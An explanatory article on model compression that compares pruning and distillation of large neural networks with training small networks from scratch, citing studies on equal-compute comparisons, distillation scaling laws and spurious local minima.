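# Why training a large neural network and then shrinking it can beat training a small one

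## Training a large network and then shrinking it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers until the function does something useful, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Larger networks usually do this better but take more computation to run, so engineers often train a large network and then shrink it, which is called model compression. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021), a survey of more than 300 papers, calls this a common strategy and notes that the exact size a task requires remains unknown.

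People usually shrink a large network so that it takes fewer resources to run. Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) calculated in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* that a network with a billion connections, run twenty times a second, would draw 12.8 watts just to fetch its weights from memory, far more than a phone can spare. The shrunken network is also often more accurate than the same small network trained from random starting values without a large network, though researchers disagree about why.

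### One step of training

A neural network is a function f(x; w), where x is the input, such as the pixels of an image, and w is the parameter vector, a list of all the network's adjustable numbers, or weights. The architecture (how many layers there are, how wide they are, and what connects to what) determines which functions the network can express, and the value of w determines which of these it computes. In the simplest case, each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and replaces any negative result with zero. In a dense network, every connection that the architecture allows is present and trained, so a layer that joins 1,000 units to 1,000 others has a million weights.

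Training also needs a loss function, which compares the network's output with the right answer and returns a larger number the worse the output is. Averaged over the training examples, the loss depends only on w, and training adjusts w to make this average small. The real aim is a small loss on new examples, which is called generalisation.

The standard method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The training program draws a small batch B of examples, works out how the loss on that batch would change if each weight rose slightly (this list of slopes is the gradient), and moves every weight a little way downhill. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, give the step in its usual form, which in the present notation is

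wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇L_B(wₜ)

where wₜ is the parameter vector after t steps, ∇L_B is the gradient of the batch's loss, and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step.

Suppose a network has a single weight, f(x; w) = w·x, and w starts at 1. The batch holds one example, with input 2 and correct answer 6. The network outputs 2. If the loss is half the squared error, its slope with respect to w is (2 − 6) × 2 = −8, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight moves from 1 to 1.8. The output is now 3.6, which is closer to 6.

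After the step, the program discards the batch. The formula doesn't refer to earlier examples, so the network retains information from them only as a change to w. The new weight alone does not reveal which example was used, since one with input 1 and right answer 9 would have produced exactly the same step. (Some variants of SGD also carry a running average of recent gradients, but they don't keep examples either.) If training runs for several epochs, or passes through the data, the program uses each example again in every epoch, whereas in single-pass training it uses each example only once.

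### Pruning

Pruning removes weights, neurons or layers from a network, usually followed by more training. The version that Han and colleagues popularised has three stages. They first train the dense network in the ordinary way, mainly to learn which connections matter. Next they delete every weight whose absolute value is below a threshold, set for each layer in proportion to the spread of its weights. Then they retrain the remaining weights from their current values, at a tenth or a hundredth of the original learning rate, to compensate for the deleted ones. They can repeat the last two stages several times.

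A mask records which connections survive. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) writes the mask m as a list of ones and zeros as long as the parameter vector w, and the pruned network as f(x; m ⊙ w), where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Suppose a network has the weights (0.8, −0.05, 0.3, −1.1, 0.02, 0.1) and the engineer wants to keep the half that are largest in absolute value. These are the first, third and fourth, so the mask is (1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) and the weights become (0.8, 0, 0.3, −1.1, 0, 0). Retraining adjusts only the three remaining weights.

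Han and colleagues cut AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy. AlexNet was thus over-parameterised in the sense that it had more parameters than it needed to represent the function finally used. (The term also commonly means that a network has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data.) Retraining let them remove all but roughly a tenth of the connections, whereas accuracy otherwise began to fall when about a third remained. The process added to training time, because the original network took 75 hours to train and retraining the pruned one took another 173.

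The benefit of pruning depends on what engineers remove as well as how much. Unstructured, or sparse, pruning deletes single weights, which leaves matrices of the same shape filled mostly with zeros. The computer then has to store the positions of the surviving weights, and hardware built for dense matrices gains little speed. Structured pruning deletes whole neurons, channels or layers. As Hoefler and colleagues point out, removing a neuron removes a full row or column from a matrix, so the result is a smaller dense network that runs on the same hardware. Unstructured pruning can also allow whole neurons to be removed, because a neuron that has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing connections contributes nothing.

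In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied both kinds of pruning to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. One method removed 16 of the 32 layers. Another kept all 32 but narrowed them from 4,096 hidden channels to 3,072. The sparse methods kept every dimension and set half of the prunable weights to zero. Each method left about 4.5 billion parameters. For a given number of parameters removed, finer cuts preserve more of the original model's performance, while coarser cuts save more time and memory when the model runs.

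### Distillation

In distillation, a smaller network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of a trained network, the teacher, on a set of inputs. The student copies none of the teacher's weights, and the two can have quite different architectures. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), who named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argued that people tend to identify a network's knowledge with its parameter values, but that it is better to think of it as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a network with a different architecture could also compute.

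The outputs of a classifier hold more than its answer. For each class i the network computes a score zᵢ, called a logit, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. It is normally 1, and raising it spreads the probability more evenly over the classes. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013) gives an example in which a teacher assigns three classes the logits 10, 20 and 30. Hinton and colleagues' example of a BMW photograph fits these logits, because a good network is very unlikely to mistake the BMW for a garbage truck and far less likely to mistake it for a carrot.

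| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot | 10 | 0.000000002 | 0.09 |
| Garbage truck | 20 | 0.00005 | 0.24 |
| BMW | 30 | 0.99995 | 0.67 |

At T = 1, the teacher's output is almost the same as the label "BMW". Raising T to 10 makes the order of the wrong answers visible, so the student can learn from it.

Hinton and colleagues train the student on a weighted average of two terms, which one can write as

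loss = (1 − λ) · T² · H(p(T), q(T)) + λ · H(y, q(1))

Here p(T) and q(T) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T, y is the true label, and H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ is the cross-entropy, which for a given p is smallest when q equals p. The first term trains the student to match the teacher's softened outputs, and the second trains it to predict the true label. They generally found that a low weight λ on the label worked best. A high temperature weakens the first term's gradient, because the gradient carries a factor 1/T and the gap between the two sets of probabilities shrinks by roughly another 1/T. Multiplying the first term by T² keeps the two terms in balance when the temperature changes.

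Suppose one student gives the teacher's own logits, 10, 20 and 30, and another gives 20, 10 and 30, rating the carrot above the truck. Both have the same cross-entropy with the label "BMW". The first term, the cross-entropy with the teacher's outputs, differs between them by only 0.0005 at T = 1 but by 0.155 at T = 10, more than 300 times as much, even before multiplying by T². Ba and Caruana train the student to match the teacher's logits instead of its probabilities, using squared error. Hinton and colleagues showed that their own method becomes equivalent to this at very high temperatures, provided the logits for each input average to zero.

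"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test of the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, a smaller one trained on the labels made 146, and the same smaller architecture made 74 when it also had to match the large network's outputs at a temperature of 20. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the large network was trained with regularisation (measures against overfitting) and shifted copies of the images, while the small one trained on labels had neither. A second test, which gives stronger evidence, removed every 3 from the examples used to train the small network on the large one's outputs. After a single offset in its output for 3s was corrected, the small network still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities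 that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

### The puzzle

Both routes produce a small network that works well, which proves that good weights exist for a network of that shape. Yet when engineers train the same small network from random weights, using SGD on the original data, it often performs worse.

Ba and Caruana trained a network with one hidden layer of 8,000 units on recorded speech, and it got 23.1 per cent of the speech sounds wrong. Another one-layer network, with about the same number of parameters, got 21.6 per cent wrong after it was trained on the same recordings, without their labels, to imitate a group of nine deep networks. Ba and Caruana concluded that a better learning algorithm should be able to train an accurate shallow network on the original data. O'Neill (2020), in *An Overview of Neural Network Compression*, traces the benefit of starting with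 a large network to a 1997 study in which pruned networks generalised better than small networks of equal size trained from random weights.

Frankle and Carbin ask the same question about pruning: if a network can be so much smaller, why not train the smaller one from the start? They report that in practice pruned architectures are harder to train from the start and reach lower accuracy. Sparse networks add another difficulty, because the mask comes from the trained large network and an engineer who started with a small one would not have it.

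SGD can do worse on a small network in two ways. It may fail to fit the training data, or it may fit the data perfectly but do badly on new examples. Frankle and Carbin saw the second on MNIST. They gave pruned networks new random weights, and down to about 5 per cent of the original size these still reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training set. But they generalised worse than the same networks restarted from their original initial weights (the "winning tickets"). Lavie and colleagues split a network's error on new data into noise that no model could remove, approximation error (the network cannot express the right function), estimation error (there are too few data to determine the function) and optimisation error (training stopped short of the best fit). If a small network has the same structure as a successful pruned one, approximation error cannot explain the gap between them.

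Training a large network and then shrinking it often beats training a small one, but not always. In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) found that for structured pruning of image networks, training the small network from scratch did as well as pruning or better. Training from scratch did worse than pruning when they removed single weights from networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Any explanation of why starting with a large network helps also has to account for the cases where it is unnecessary.

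Hinton and colleagues compared training and deploying a neural network to the life stages of an insect. Many insects have a larval form suited to extracting energy and nutrients from their surroundings, and a different adult form suited to travelling and reproducing. Training and deployment also have different requirements. Training must extract structure from a very large, repetitive dataset, but it can be slow and use a huge amount of computation. A deployed network must answer many users quickly and with little computation. The comparison makes using a different network for each stage seem sensible, but it doesn't explain why a large network is better for training. There are three main candidate explanations.

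The optimisation explanation is that gradient descent finds good solutions more easily in a larger space. *Neural Net Sparsity*, an online bibliography, describes a common version of this argument, in which large networks have smoother loss landscapes, while a small network can get stuck at a poor solution because it has no free parameters that would provide a way out.

According to the storage explanation, a training example may contain information that turns out to be useful only later, after the network has learned something else. By then, the batch containing the example has been discarded. A large network has room to store the information in its parameters until it is needed, and engineers can remove the surplus capacity once the relevant information has been identified.

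The estimation explanation is statistical and could hold even if training always found the best possible fit to the data. *Provable Benefits of Overparameterization in Model Compression* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows that even in linear regression, fitting many features and then pruning can give better weights for the features that are kept than fitting only those features from the start. This can happen even when the experimenter already knows which features matter most.

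## How much training large first helps

The benefit of starting with a large network depends on how much training the small network gets when engineers train it from scratch. Researchers have compared the two routes on four different terms:

- At equal final size, both networks end up with the same number of parameters, and the cost of training doesn't count.
- At equal data, the network trained from scratch sees as many examples as the other route used. Some researchers count only the examples used after pruning, while others add those that trained the large network.
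- At equal total compute, the network trained from scratch gets all the computation that the other route spent on training the large network and shrinking it. A small network needs less computation per example, so it can see more of them.
- With a free large model, someone else has already trained and released the large network, so only the cost of shrinking it counts.

In one experiment on language models, whether training large first helped depended on how the two approaches were compared. Xu and colleagues trained a network with the architecture of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens of web text (a token is a word or part of a word). They then removed 16 of its 32 layers and trained the rest on another 50 billion tokens. They also trained 16-layer networks of the same shape from random weights. The table gives the average accuracy on eight tests of common sense, science and reading. The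 compute column is calculated from their count of the operations each network needs to process a text.

| How the 16-layer network was made | Tokens | Compute | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned from 32 layers | 200 billion before pruning, 50 billion after | 100% | 64.4% |
| From scratch | 50 billion | 12% | 60.7% |
| From scratch | 250 billion | 59% | 66.2% |
| From scratch | 500 billion | 117% | 67.3% |

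If we count only the training done after pruning, the pruned network does better than the small one by 3.7 points. If we count all the training data, it does worse by 1.8 points. At equal total compute, the small network could train on about 426 billion tokens, which lies between the last two rows, so the pruned network does worse by between 2 and 3 points. All four networks have the same final size, so a comparison at equal size could favour either method, depending on how long the small network trained.

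### Early comparisons

Zhu and Gupta (2017), in *To prune, or not to prune*, compared large networks that they had pruned with small dense ones. They deleted the smallest weights gradually during training, quickly at first and then more slowly, so that the remaining weights could adjust. If p is the fraction of the pruning period that has passed and s is the final share of zeros, the share at that moment is

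s · (1 − (1 − p)³)

With a target of 90 per cent zeros, the network has already lost 79 per cent of its weights halfway through pruning. Zhu and Gupta tried this pruning method on an image classifier designed for phones, a model that predicts the next word, and a translation system. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. BLEU scores a translation by its overlap with a human one, so higher is better.

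| Task and measure | Large network, pruned | Small dense network |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 61.8% with 0.46 million weights | 50.6% with 0.46 million |
| ImageNet, accuracy | 67.7% with 1.09 million | 63.7% with 1.32 million |
| Next word, perplexity | 80.24 with 6.6 million | 83.37 with 19.8 million |
| English to German, BLEU | 26.19 with 23 million | 26.05 with 81 million |

These gaps are large, and storing the positions of the surviving weights reduces them only a little. The pruned image network in the first row takes up 2.07 megabytes, against 1.84 for the dense one. But the comparison matches the networks only on final size. The pruned network was trained as a larger network, and it also has a different shape, wide and sparse instead of narrow and dense. The survey *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020) found that sparse networks tend to beat dense ones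 with the same number of parameters, so some of the advantage may come from the shape.

Liu and colleagues separated the two by training the pruned shape itself from random weights. They gave it two budgets. One had as many epochs as the large network's training. The other had as much computation, which meant more epochs, although on ImageNet they never went beyond double the number. Their results on ImageNet include these accuracies:

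| What they removed | Pruned and retrained | From scratch, equal epochs | From scratch, more epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters from ResNet-34 | 72.56% | 72.77% | 73.03% |
| Half the channels of VGG-11 | 68.62% | 70.00% | 71.18% |
| 60% of single weights in VGG-16 | 73.63% | 71.50% | 73.42% |
| 60% of single weights in ResNet-50 | 76.09% | 73.69% | 74.91% |

For structured pruning (the first two rows), training from scratch was at least as good even at equal epochs. VGG-11 with half its channels, trained from scratch, even beat the full-sized network's 70.84 per cent. When Liu and colleagues removed single weights, the pruned networks did better than those trained from scratch, but training the latter for extra epochs cut the gap by about half for ResNet-50 and by nine tenths for VGG-16. The cap on epochs meant that these sparse networks got somewhat less computation than the large network's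 training used, so the remaining gap may overstate the benefit of training large first. On CIFAR, a pair of smaller image collections, training from scratch generally matched pruning until 95 per cent of the weights were gone, after which results were mixed.

Liu and colleagues suggested that earlier researchers found larger benefits because they gave the small network too little computation or chose its training settings less carefully. This fits a pattern in the pruning survey, where many pruned networks beat networks of the same sparse shape that were trained from scratch for only as many steps as the pruned ones were fine-tuned. That is a small number of steps for a network that starts from random weights.

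Training settings also affected the advantage of Frankle and Carbin's winning tickets, sparse networks that did better when trained from their original initial weights than from new random ones. Liu and colleagues removed 80 per cent of the weights of VGG-16 and trained the rest on CIFAR-10. At a learning rate of 0.01, the network reached 92.75 per cent accuracy from its original initial weights and 92.07 per cent from new random ones. At the more usual rate of 0.1, both accuracies were higher and nearly the same, at 93.74 and 93.72 per cent.

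Training a large network first may be needed to find a good shape for the small one. Some pruning methods automatically determine how many channels to keep in each layer. Liu and colleagues trained VGG networks with shapes found this way from scratch, and they matched the accuracy of uniformly narrowed networks, also trained from scratch, with a fifth as many parameters. On ResNets and DenseNets, the discovered shapes were often no better than uniform ones. A good shape can also be reused without training another large network. Proportions learned from one VGG network on CIFAR-10 worked well for a deeper one on CIFAR-100.

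The strongest early evidence that training large first helps at roughly equal compute comes from language models. In *Train Large, Then Compress*, Li, Wallace and colleagues (2020) trained versions of RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in hidden words, with 3 to 24 layers and 256 to 1,536 hidden units per layer. They measured how long each version took per step on one graphics processor and gave it as many steps as would fit into a million seconds, or about twelve days, so the large versions took fewer steps. They then fine-tuned each model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compressed it by either storing the weights with fewer bits or repeatedly deleting the smallest 15 per cent of weights and retraining briefly. For most memory budgets, a heavily compressed large model was more accurate than a lightly compressed small one.

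The large models did better because they needed fewer steps to reach a given loss, which more than made up for their slower steps, and because compression reduced their accuracy less. They were also further from the end of their training, which might have made them easier to compress. Li and colleagues checked this by compressing models at different points in training, and found that the drop in accuracy depended on a model's size and hardly at all on how long it had trained.

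The advantage required plenty of data. With 5 per cent of the full training set of about 3.4 billion words, a 24-layer model trained no faster than a 12-layer one. With 1 per cent, the largest models overfitted and ended up worse. Models could also be too large. In translation, a six-layer model with 2,048 hidden units improved more slowly over time than one with 1,024.

These results conflict less with those of Liu and colleagues than they seem to. Li and colleagues deleted individual weights, and Liu and colleagues also found an advantage on ImageNet when individual weights were deleted. Neither group showed that training a large network helps produce a smaller dense one at equal compute.

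### Pruning large language models

Two methods from 2024 prune large language models into smaller ones. Sheared LLaMA, by Xia and colleagues, attaches a mask value to each layer, channel and attention head (a unit that relates the words of a text to one another). It trains these values together with the weights, and adds a penalty that grows as the network's shape departs from a target set in advance. Minitron, by Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, chooses what to cut by running a sample of text through the network. It removes the block of consecutive layers whose absence raises the loss least, and ranks channels by the size of their outputs to decide which to cut. The pruned network then learns from the original by distillation.

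Xu and colleagues tested both methods without distillation, alongside another structured method, FLAP, and two sparse ones, Wanda and SparseGPT. They ran each sparse method free to remove any weights, and also in a "2:4" pattern that keeps two of every four weights, which some processors can exploit. Each method removed about half the parameters. As before, the pruned networks were trained on 200 billion tokens before pruning and 50 billion after. Each figure is the average accuracy on the eight tests.

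| Method | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | Pruned | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron, fewer layers | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Minitron, narrower layers | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| FLAP | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Sheared LLaMA | 58.4% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 61.5% | 66.7% | 66.2% |
| Wanda, unrestricted | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 62.1% | 66.7% | 67.1% |
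| SparseGPT, unrestricted | 61.9% | 67.5% | 66.3% |

With 50 billion tokens of training, every pruned network beat its counterpart trained from scratch, by between 3.7 and 8.8 points. The inherited weights helped even when pruning had wrecked the network's predictions. Right after Minitron narrowed the layers, perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles was above 36,000, but training on 50 billion tokens lowered it to 9.01. A network of the same shape trained from scratch on those tokens reached only 11.17.

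The last column is less clear. Xu and colleagues concluded that when training from scratch gets all 250 billion tokens, it catches up with structured pruning but not with sparse pruning. Their averages only partly support this. Two structured methods, FLAP and Sheared LLaMA, still beat training from scratch, while SparseGPT in the 2:4 pattern, a sparse method, no longer does. Most of these gaps are also small. The sampling errors they report for the individual tests imply an error of about 0.4 points on each average. They also trained each network only once, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between runs.

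The choice of baseline also matters, because the network trained from scratch in each row has the shape that the pruning method produced, and some shapes are better than others. The best small dense network trained from scratch, in the shape that Minitron produced for narrower layers, scored 67.5 per cent. An engineer who chose that shape and trained it from scratch would have done better than with any of the structured pruning methods, and scored only 0.6 points lower than with the best sparse one. The sparse networks trained from scratch also depended partly on the large network, since their masks came from it.

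FLAP remains the strongest case for structured pruning, at least when measured by perplexity. Its pruned network reached a perplexity of 7.97 on the Wikipedia articles. The same shape trained from scratch on 500 billion tokens, which took more compute than the whole pruning process, reached 8.28, and Minitron's better shape reached 8.15. However, FLAP's accuracy lead over its own shape trained from scratch had disappeared by 500 billion tokens. Pruning a large network can therefore give a smaller dense one an advantage that equal compute doesn't remove, depending on the pruning method and the measure.

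### Model families made by pruning and distillation

Developers now combine pruning and distillation to produce families of models. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Mistral made three smaller models from Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion parameters. The developers pruned it to 14 billion parameters, then to 8 billion and finally to 3 billion. After each cut, they distilled the original model into the pruned one.

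Each model trained on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, whereas the developers say Qwen 3, a family of similar models from another company, trained on 36 trillion. The results are close. The 14-billion-parameter model scores 67.6 per cent on a test of competition mathematics and 74.9 on a trivia test, against 62.0 and 70.3 for the Qwen model of the same size. On a broad test of academic knowledge, it scores 82.0 against Qwen's 83.7, and the 8-billion-parameter models score 79.3 and 79.4.

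*Ministral 3* presents this as evidence that the models took a fraction of the compute that training from scratch would. That is plausible for a company that already owns the 24-billion-parameter model, but the token counts leave out that model's training. The paper also reports no model of the same size trained from scratch on the same data, and the Qwen models differ in data and architecture as well as initialization. The later training also seems to have helped, because the 14-billion model scores almost 12 points higher in mathematics than its 24-billion parent.

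Even a teacher that already exists adds computation to the student's training, because it has to process the text too. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running a model takes about two. For the 3-billion-parameter student, that is 18 billion operations per token for its own training and 48 billion for the teacher's outputs. With the same total computation, a 3-billion-parameter model could train from scratch on between three and four times as many tokens. That is at most about 11 trillion tokens, still far fewer than Qwen 3 used.

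Other developers have used similar methods. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a small model made in two rounds of pruning and distillation. The first round produced a half-sized model, which then served as one of the teachers in the second.

A pruned model can have a good average on standard tests and still do much worse than the original on other tasks. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examines a published Minitron model that lost half its layers and then learned from the original on about 94 billion tokens. After further fine-tuning, it solved 23.9 per cent of school mathematics problems and 15.3 per cent of short programming tasks, which are 49 and 34 per cent of the unpruned model's scores. The comparison doesn't include a model of the same size trained from scratch, so it can't show which method is better. But the results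 suggest that pruning may preserve the ability to choose between given answers better than the ability to work one out over many steps.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

The most systematic evidence on distillation comes from Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned only from the teachers' outputs, and the two trained on different parts of the same collection of web text. In some experiments, they held the teacher fixed and varied the student's size and data, and in others they did the reverse.

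Their starting point is a formula for ordinary training, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters stand for positive constants that they fit to experiments:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L is the loss on new text, and E is the part of it that no model could remove. As D grows, the term with B shrinks towards zero, and the loss approaches a floor that depends only on N. Busbridge and colleagues fitted a similar law for distillation, which predicts the student's loss from the student's size, the number of tokens it trains on, and the teacher's loss. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss.

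"Distillation Scaling Laws" reports that distillation can't bring a student below the loss that ordinary training reaches when both have enough data or compute. A teacher can help a student approach this loss sooner, though researchers still disagree about why. Distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only if the student's total tokens or compute stay below a threshold, which rises with the student's size, and the teacher already exists or has uses beyond training this one student. For an engineer who wants a single small model and has no teacher, training the small model directly is therefore the better choice.

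A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. As the teacher improves, its outputs become harder for the student to match, and eventually the student gets worse, an effect known as the capacity gap. *Ministral 3* reports the same problem. In the main phase of training, its 14-billion-parameter model learned more from the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1 than from the stronger Mistral Medium 3.

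### Narrow models and skills that build on others

A small network may not need all the abilities of a large one. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied how best to make a small network that does one thing well. They started with a classifier of handwritten digits that had two hidden layers of 1,200 units each, and wanted a small network that recognised only even digits with at least 97 per cent accuracy. They compared pruning the large network, distilling it, and training from scratch, and recorded how many hidden units and training examples each needed. Pruning did best, and only pruning could consistently produce networks with fewer than 25 hidden units that met the target.

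Michaud and colleagues repeated the comparison on Python code. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, and retrained it on Python files. They also trained networks of nine sizes from scratch, both in the ordinary way and with an 8-billion-parameter model as teacher. Pruning needed much less data than either of these methods to reach a given loss at a given size. They call this result tentative because they didn't adjust the training settings for each size. The comparison also favors pruning because the data count excludes the text originally used to train Llama-3.2-1B.

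After enough retraining, deleting units from the language model at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least important for Python. Since the choice of units mattered so little, even with no restriction on which ones to keep, the advantage over training a small model must come mostly from the large model's earlier training.

Michaud and colleagues also showed why broad training might be necessary for a narrow skill. They built an artificial task in which each input has 64 task bits and four control bits. Each control bit switches on a fixed group of four task bits, and the network has to determine whether the switched-on groups together contain an odd or even number of ones. The answer depends on four task bits when one control bit is on and 16 when all four are on. The input doesn't show which task bits belong to which group.

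Of 40 networks with two hidden layers of 128 units trained on a mixture of the four easy tasks and the hard one, 27 learned the hard task within 2 billion examples, most of them within 200 million. Another 40 networks saw only the hard task, and none learned it within 2 billion examples. The mixture worked better even though only a fifth of its examples were of the hard task. This is probably because a network trained on the mixture first learns to find the answer for each group and then combines the four answers, so it never has to discover the 16-bit rule all at once.

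This experiment supports training on broad data, but not using a large network as such. Widening the network didn't make learning more reliable. With a single hidden layer of 128 units, 19 of 40 networks learned the hard task from the mixture. With 361 units and nearly three times as many parameters, 16 did. Adding a second hidden layer helped more than putting the same number of parameters in one wide layer. A small network might therefore do just as well if it were trained directly on the broad data. Michaud and colleagues describe the task as contrived and say it is unclear how often real skills depend on one another so strongly.

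### When there is a benefit

The benefit is clearest when a suitable large model already exists and the engineer can do only a little more training. Xu and colleagues removed half the layers of a large network, then trained the pruned network and a small one on equal amounts of data. The pruned network led by 10.9 points after 10 billion tokens, 3.7 after 50 billion, 1.0 after 250 billion and 0.8 after 500 billion. The distillation threshold follows the same pattern, since the more training the small network gets, the less it gains from the large one.

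The large network also shouldn't be too much larger than the small one. Zhu and Gupta recommend starting with a network five to ten times the target size. In their experiments on predicting the next word, a medium-sized network cut to 3 million weights reached a perplexity of 85.2 (lower is better), while a large one cut to 3.3 million reached only 87.8. The method of pruning matters too. When Xu and colleagues kept only 2 of 32 layers, the pruned network did no better than one trained from scratch, even with equal data after pruning. When they removed the same share of parameters by narrowing the layers instead, the pruned network did better by 5.1 points.

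If engineers have to train the large network themselves, the benefit is much less certain. They can divide the compute among several small models made from it, as Mistral did with three. For a single small model, the best evidence of a benefit comes from deleting individual weights when there is enough data to keep the large network from overfitting, though the resulting networks are often no faster on ordinary hardware. Training a single small dense model from scratch with the same total compute usually works as well or better. The main exception is FLAP, which reached a lower perplexity than training from scratch.

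## The optimisation explanation: a larger space is easier to search

According to the optimisation explanation, a small network is more likely to get stuck during training because it has fewer directions to move in. SGD moves in directions that lower the loss, so it can stop at a point where every small step would raise the loss, even though much better weights exist elsewhere.

"Easier" here can mean that a larger network reaches a lower training loss, reaches the same loss in fewer steps, or does better on new examples. Evidence for one of these isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

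### Minima, saddles and an extra parameter

At most settings of the weights, the gradient gives a direction that lowers the loss, but at a critical point the gradient is zero and gives no direction. A critical point is a local minimum if no small step lowers the loss. It is a saddle point if the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, as at the top of a mountain pass. The global minimum is the lowest loss of all, and a local minimum with a higher loss is called spurious.

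The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, helps distinguish minima from other critical points. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. If they are all positive, the critical point is a minimum. The loss curves downwards along any direction whose eigenvalue is negative.

An extra parameter can turn a minimum into a saddle. Suppose the loss is

L(a, b) = a² + (1 − b²)²

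and that b is fixed at 0, so that training can change only a. The loss is then a² + 1, and training ends at a = 0 with a loss of 1. Now let training change b as well. At a = 0 and b = 0 both slopes are still zero, but the curvature in the direction of b is −4. A small step to b = 0.1 lowers the loss from 1 to 0.98, and from there gradient descent continues to b = 1, where the loss is 0. A random start almost never puts b at exactly 0, so the old dead end no longer traps anything.

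Some extra parameters don't help. If the loss had been a² + 1 + b², freeing b would have changed nothing. The optimisation explanation therefore depends on whether real networks are more like the first example or this one.

### A network that can't copy another of its own size

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied a very simple case in which one network learns to imitate another. The target network has k neurons and computes

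[v₁·x]₊ + [v₂·x]₊ + … + [vₖ·x]₊

where x is the input, each v is a neuron's weight vector, and [z]₊ means z if z is positive and zero otherwise. (A neuron of this kind is called a ReLU.) The target's weight vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The network in training has the same form, with n neurons and random starting weights. Its loss is half the squared difference between the two outputs, averaged over all inputs from a normal distribution. A formula gives this average exactly, so Safran and Shamir needed no sample of examples.

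This makes the experiment an unusually clean test of the optimisation explanation, because if training fails, only the search can be responsible. With n = k, the trained network can represent the target perfectly. Every step uses the exact average over all possible inputs, so there is no shortage of data, and the network doesn't have to store information from discarded examples.

Gradient descent often failed. Safran and Shamir ran it 1,000 times for each pair of network sizes and recorded how many runs ended at a spurious local minimum.

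| Neurons in the target | Same number in the trained network | One more | Two more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found | none found |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none found |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none found |
| 18 | 90.0% | 36.9% | none found |

For the 18-neuron target, about one run in ten succeeded with 18 neurons and nearly two in three with 19, and no run got stuck with 20. Safran and Shamir also gave a computer-assisted proof that spurious minima exist when the network and target have the same number of neurons, for every size from 6 to 20. They tested no network with more than 20 neurons, and the failure rate with one extra neuron was still rising at that point, so larger targets may need more than two extra neurons.

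With six neurons, three runs got stuck, all in the same way. Five neurons each pointed almost exactly along one of the target's weight vectors, but also leaned slightly towards the sixth. The last neuron should have matched the sixth vector but pointed away from it. To reach the solution, it would have to turn around while the other five stopped compensating for it, and every small change in that direction raises the loss. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) shows that such errors are typical in a similar two-layer setting, where the local minima fall into families according to how many neurons point away from the target's vectors.

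### What an extra neuron changes

A ReLU neuron can be split into two neurons, each with input weights half as large, without changing what the network computes. The two neurons can then move in ways that the original could not. For example, a neuron with input weights (2, 0) can be split into two with weights (1, 0), which can then tilt in opposite directions, to (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5).

| Input | Original neuron | Two tilted neurons |
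|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 4 | 2.5 + 1.5 = 4 |
| (−2, 1) | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |

The output increases for inputs near the boundary where the original neuron switches on and stays the same elsewhere. No small change to a single neuron has this effect. If a network is stuck at a minimum where its output is on average too low near that boundary, tilting the halves apart lowers the loss, so the minimum has become a saddle point.

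Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) proved in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* that this way out exists under certain conditions. If a network at a spurious minimum has no more neurons than the target, and the lengths of its weight vectors add up to at most k, then it has at least one neuron whose splitting turns the minimum into a saddle, however the weights are shared between the parts. They couldn't prove that all minima meet the condition on lengths, but every minimum they found in experiments with 6 to 100 neurons did, and splitting any of the neurons turned it into a saddle.

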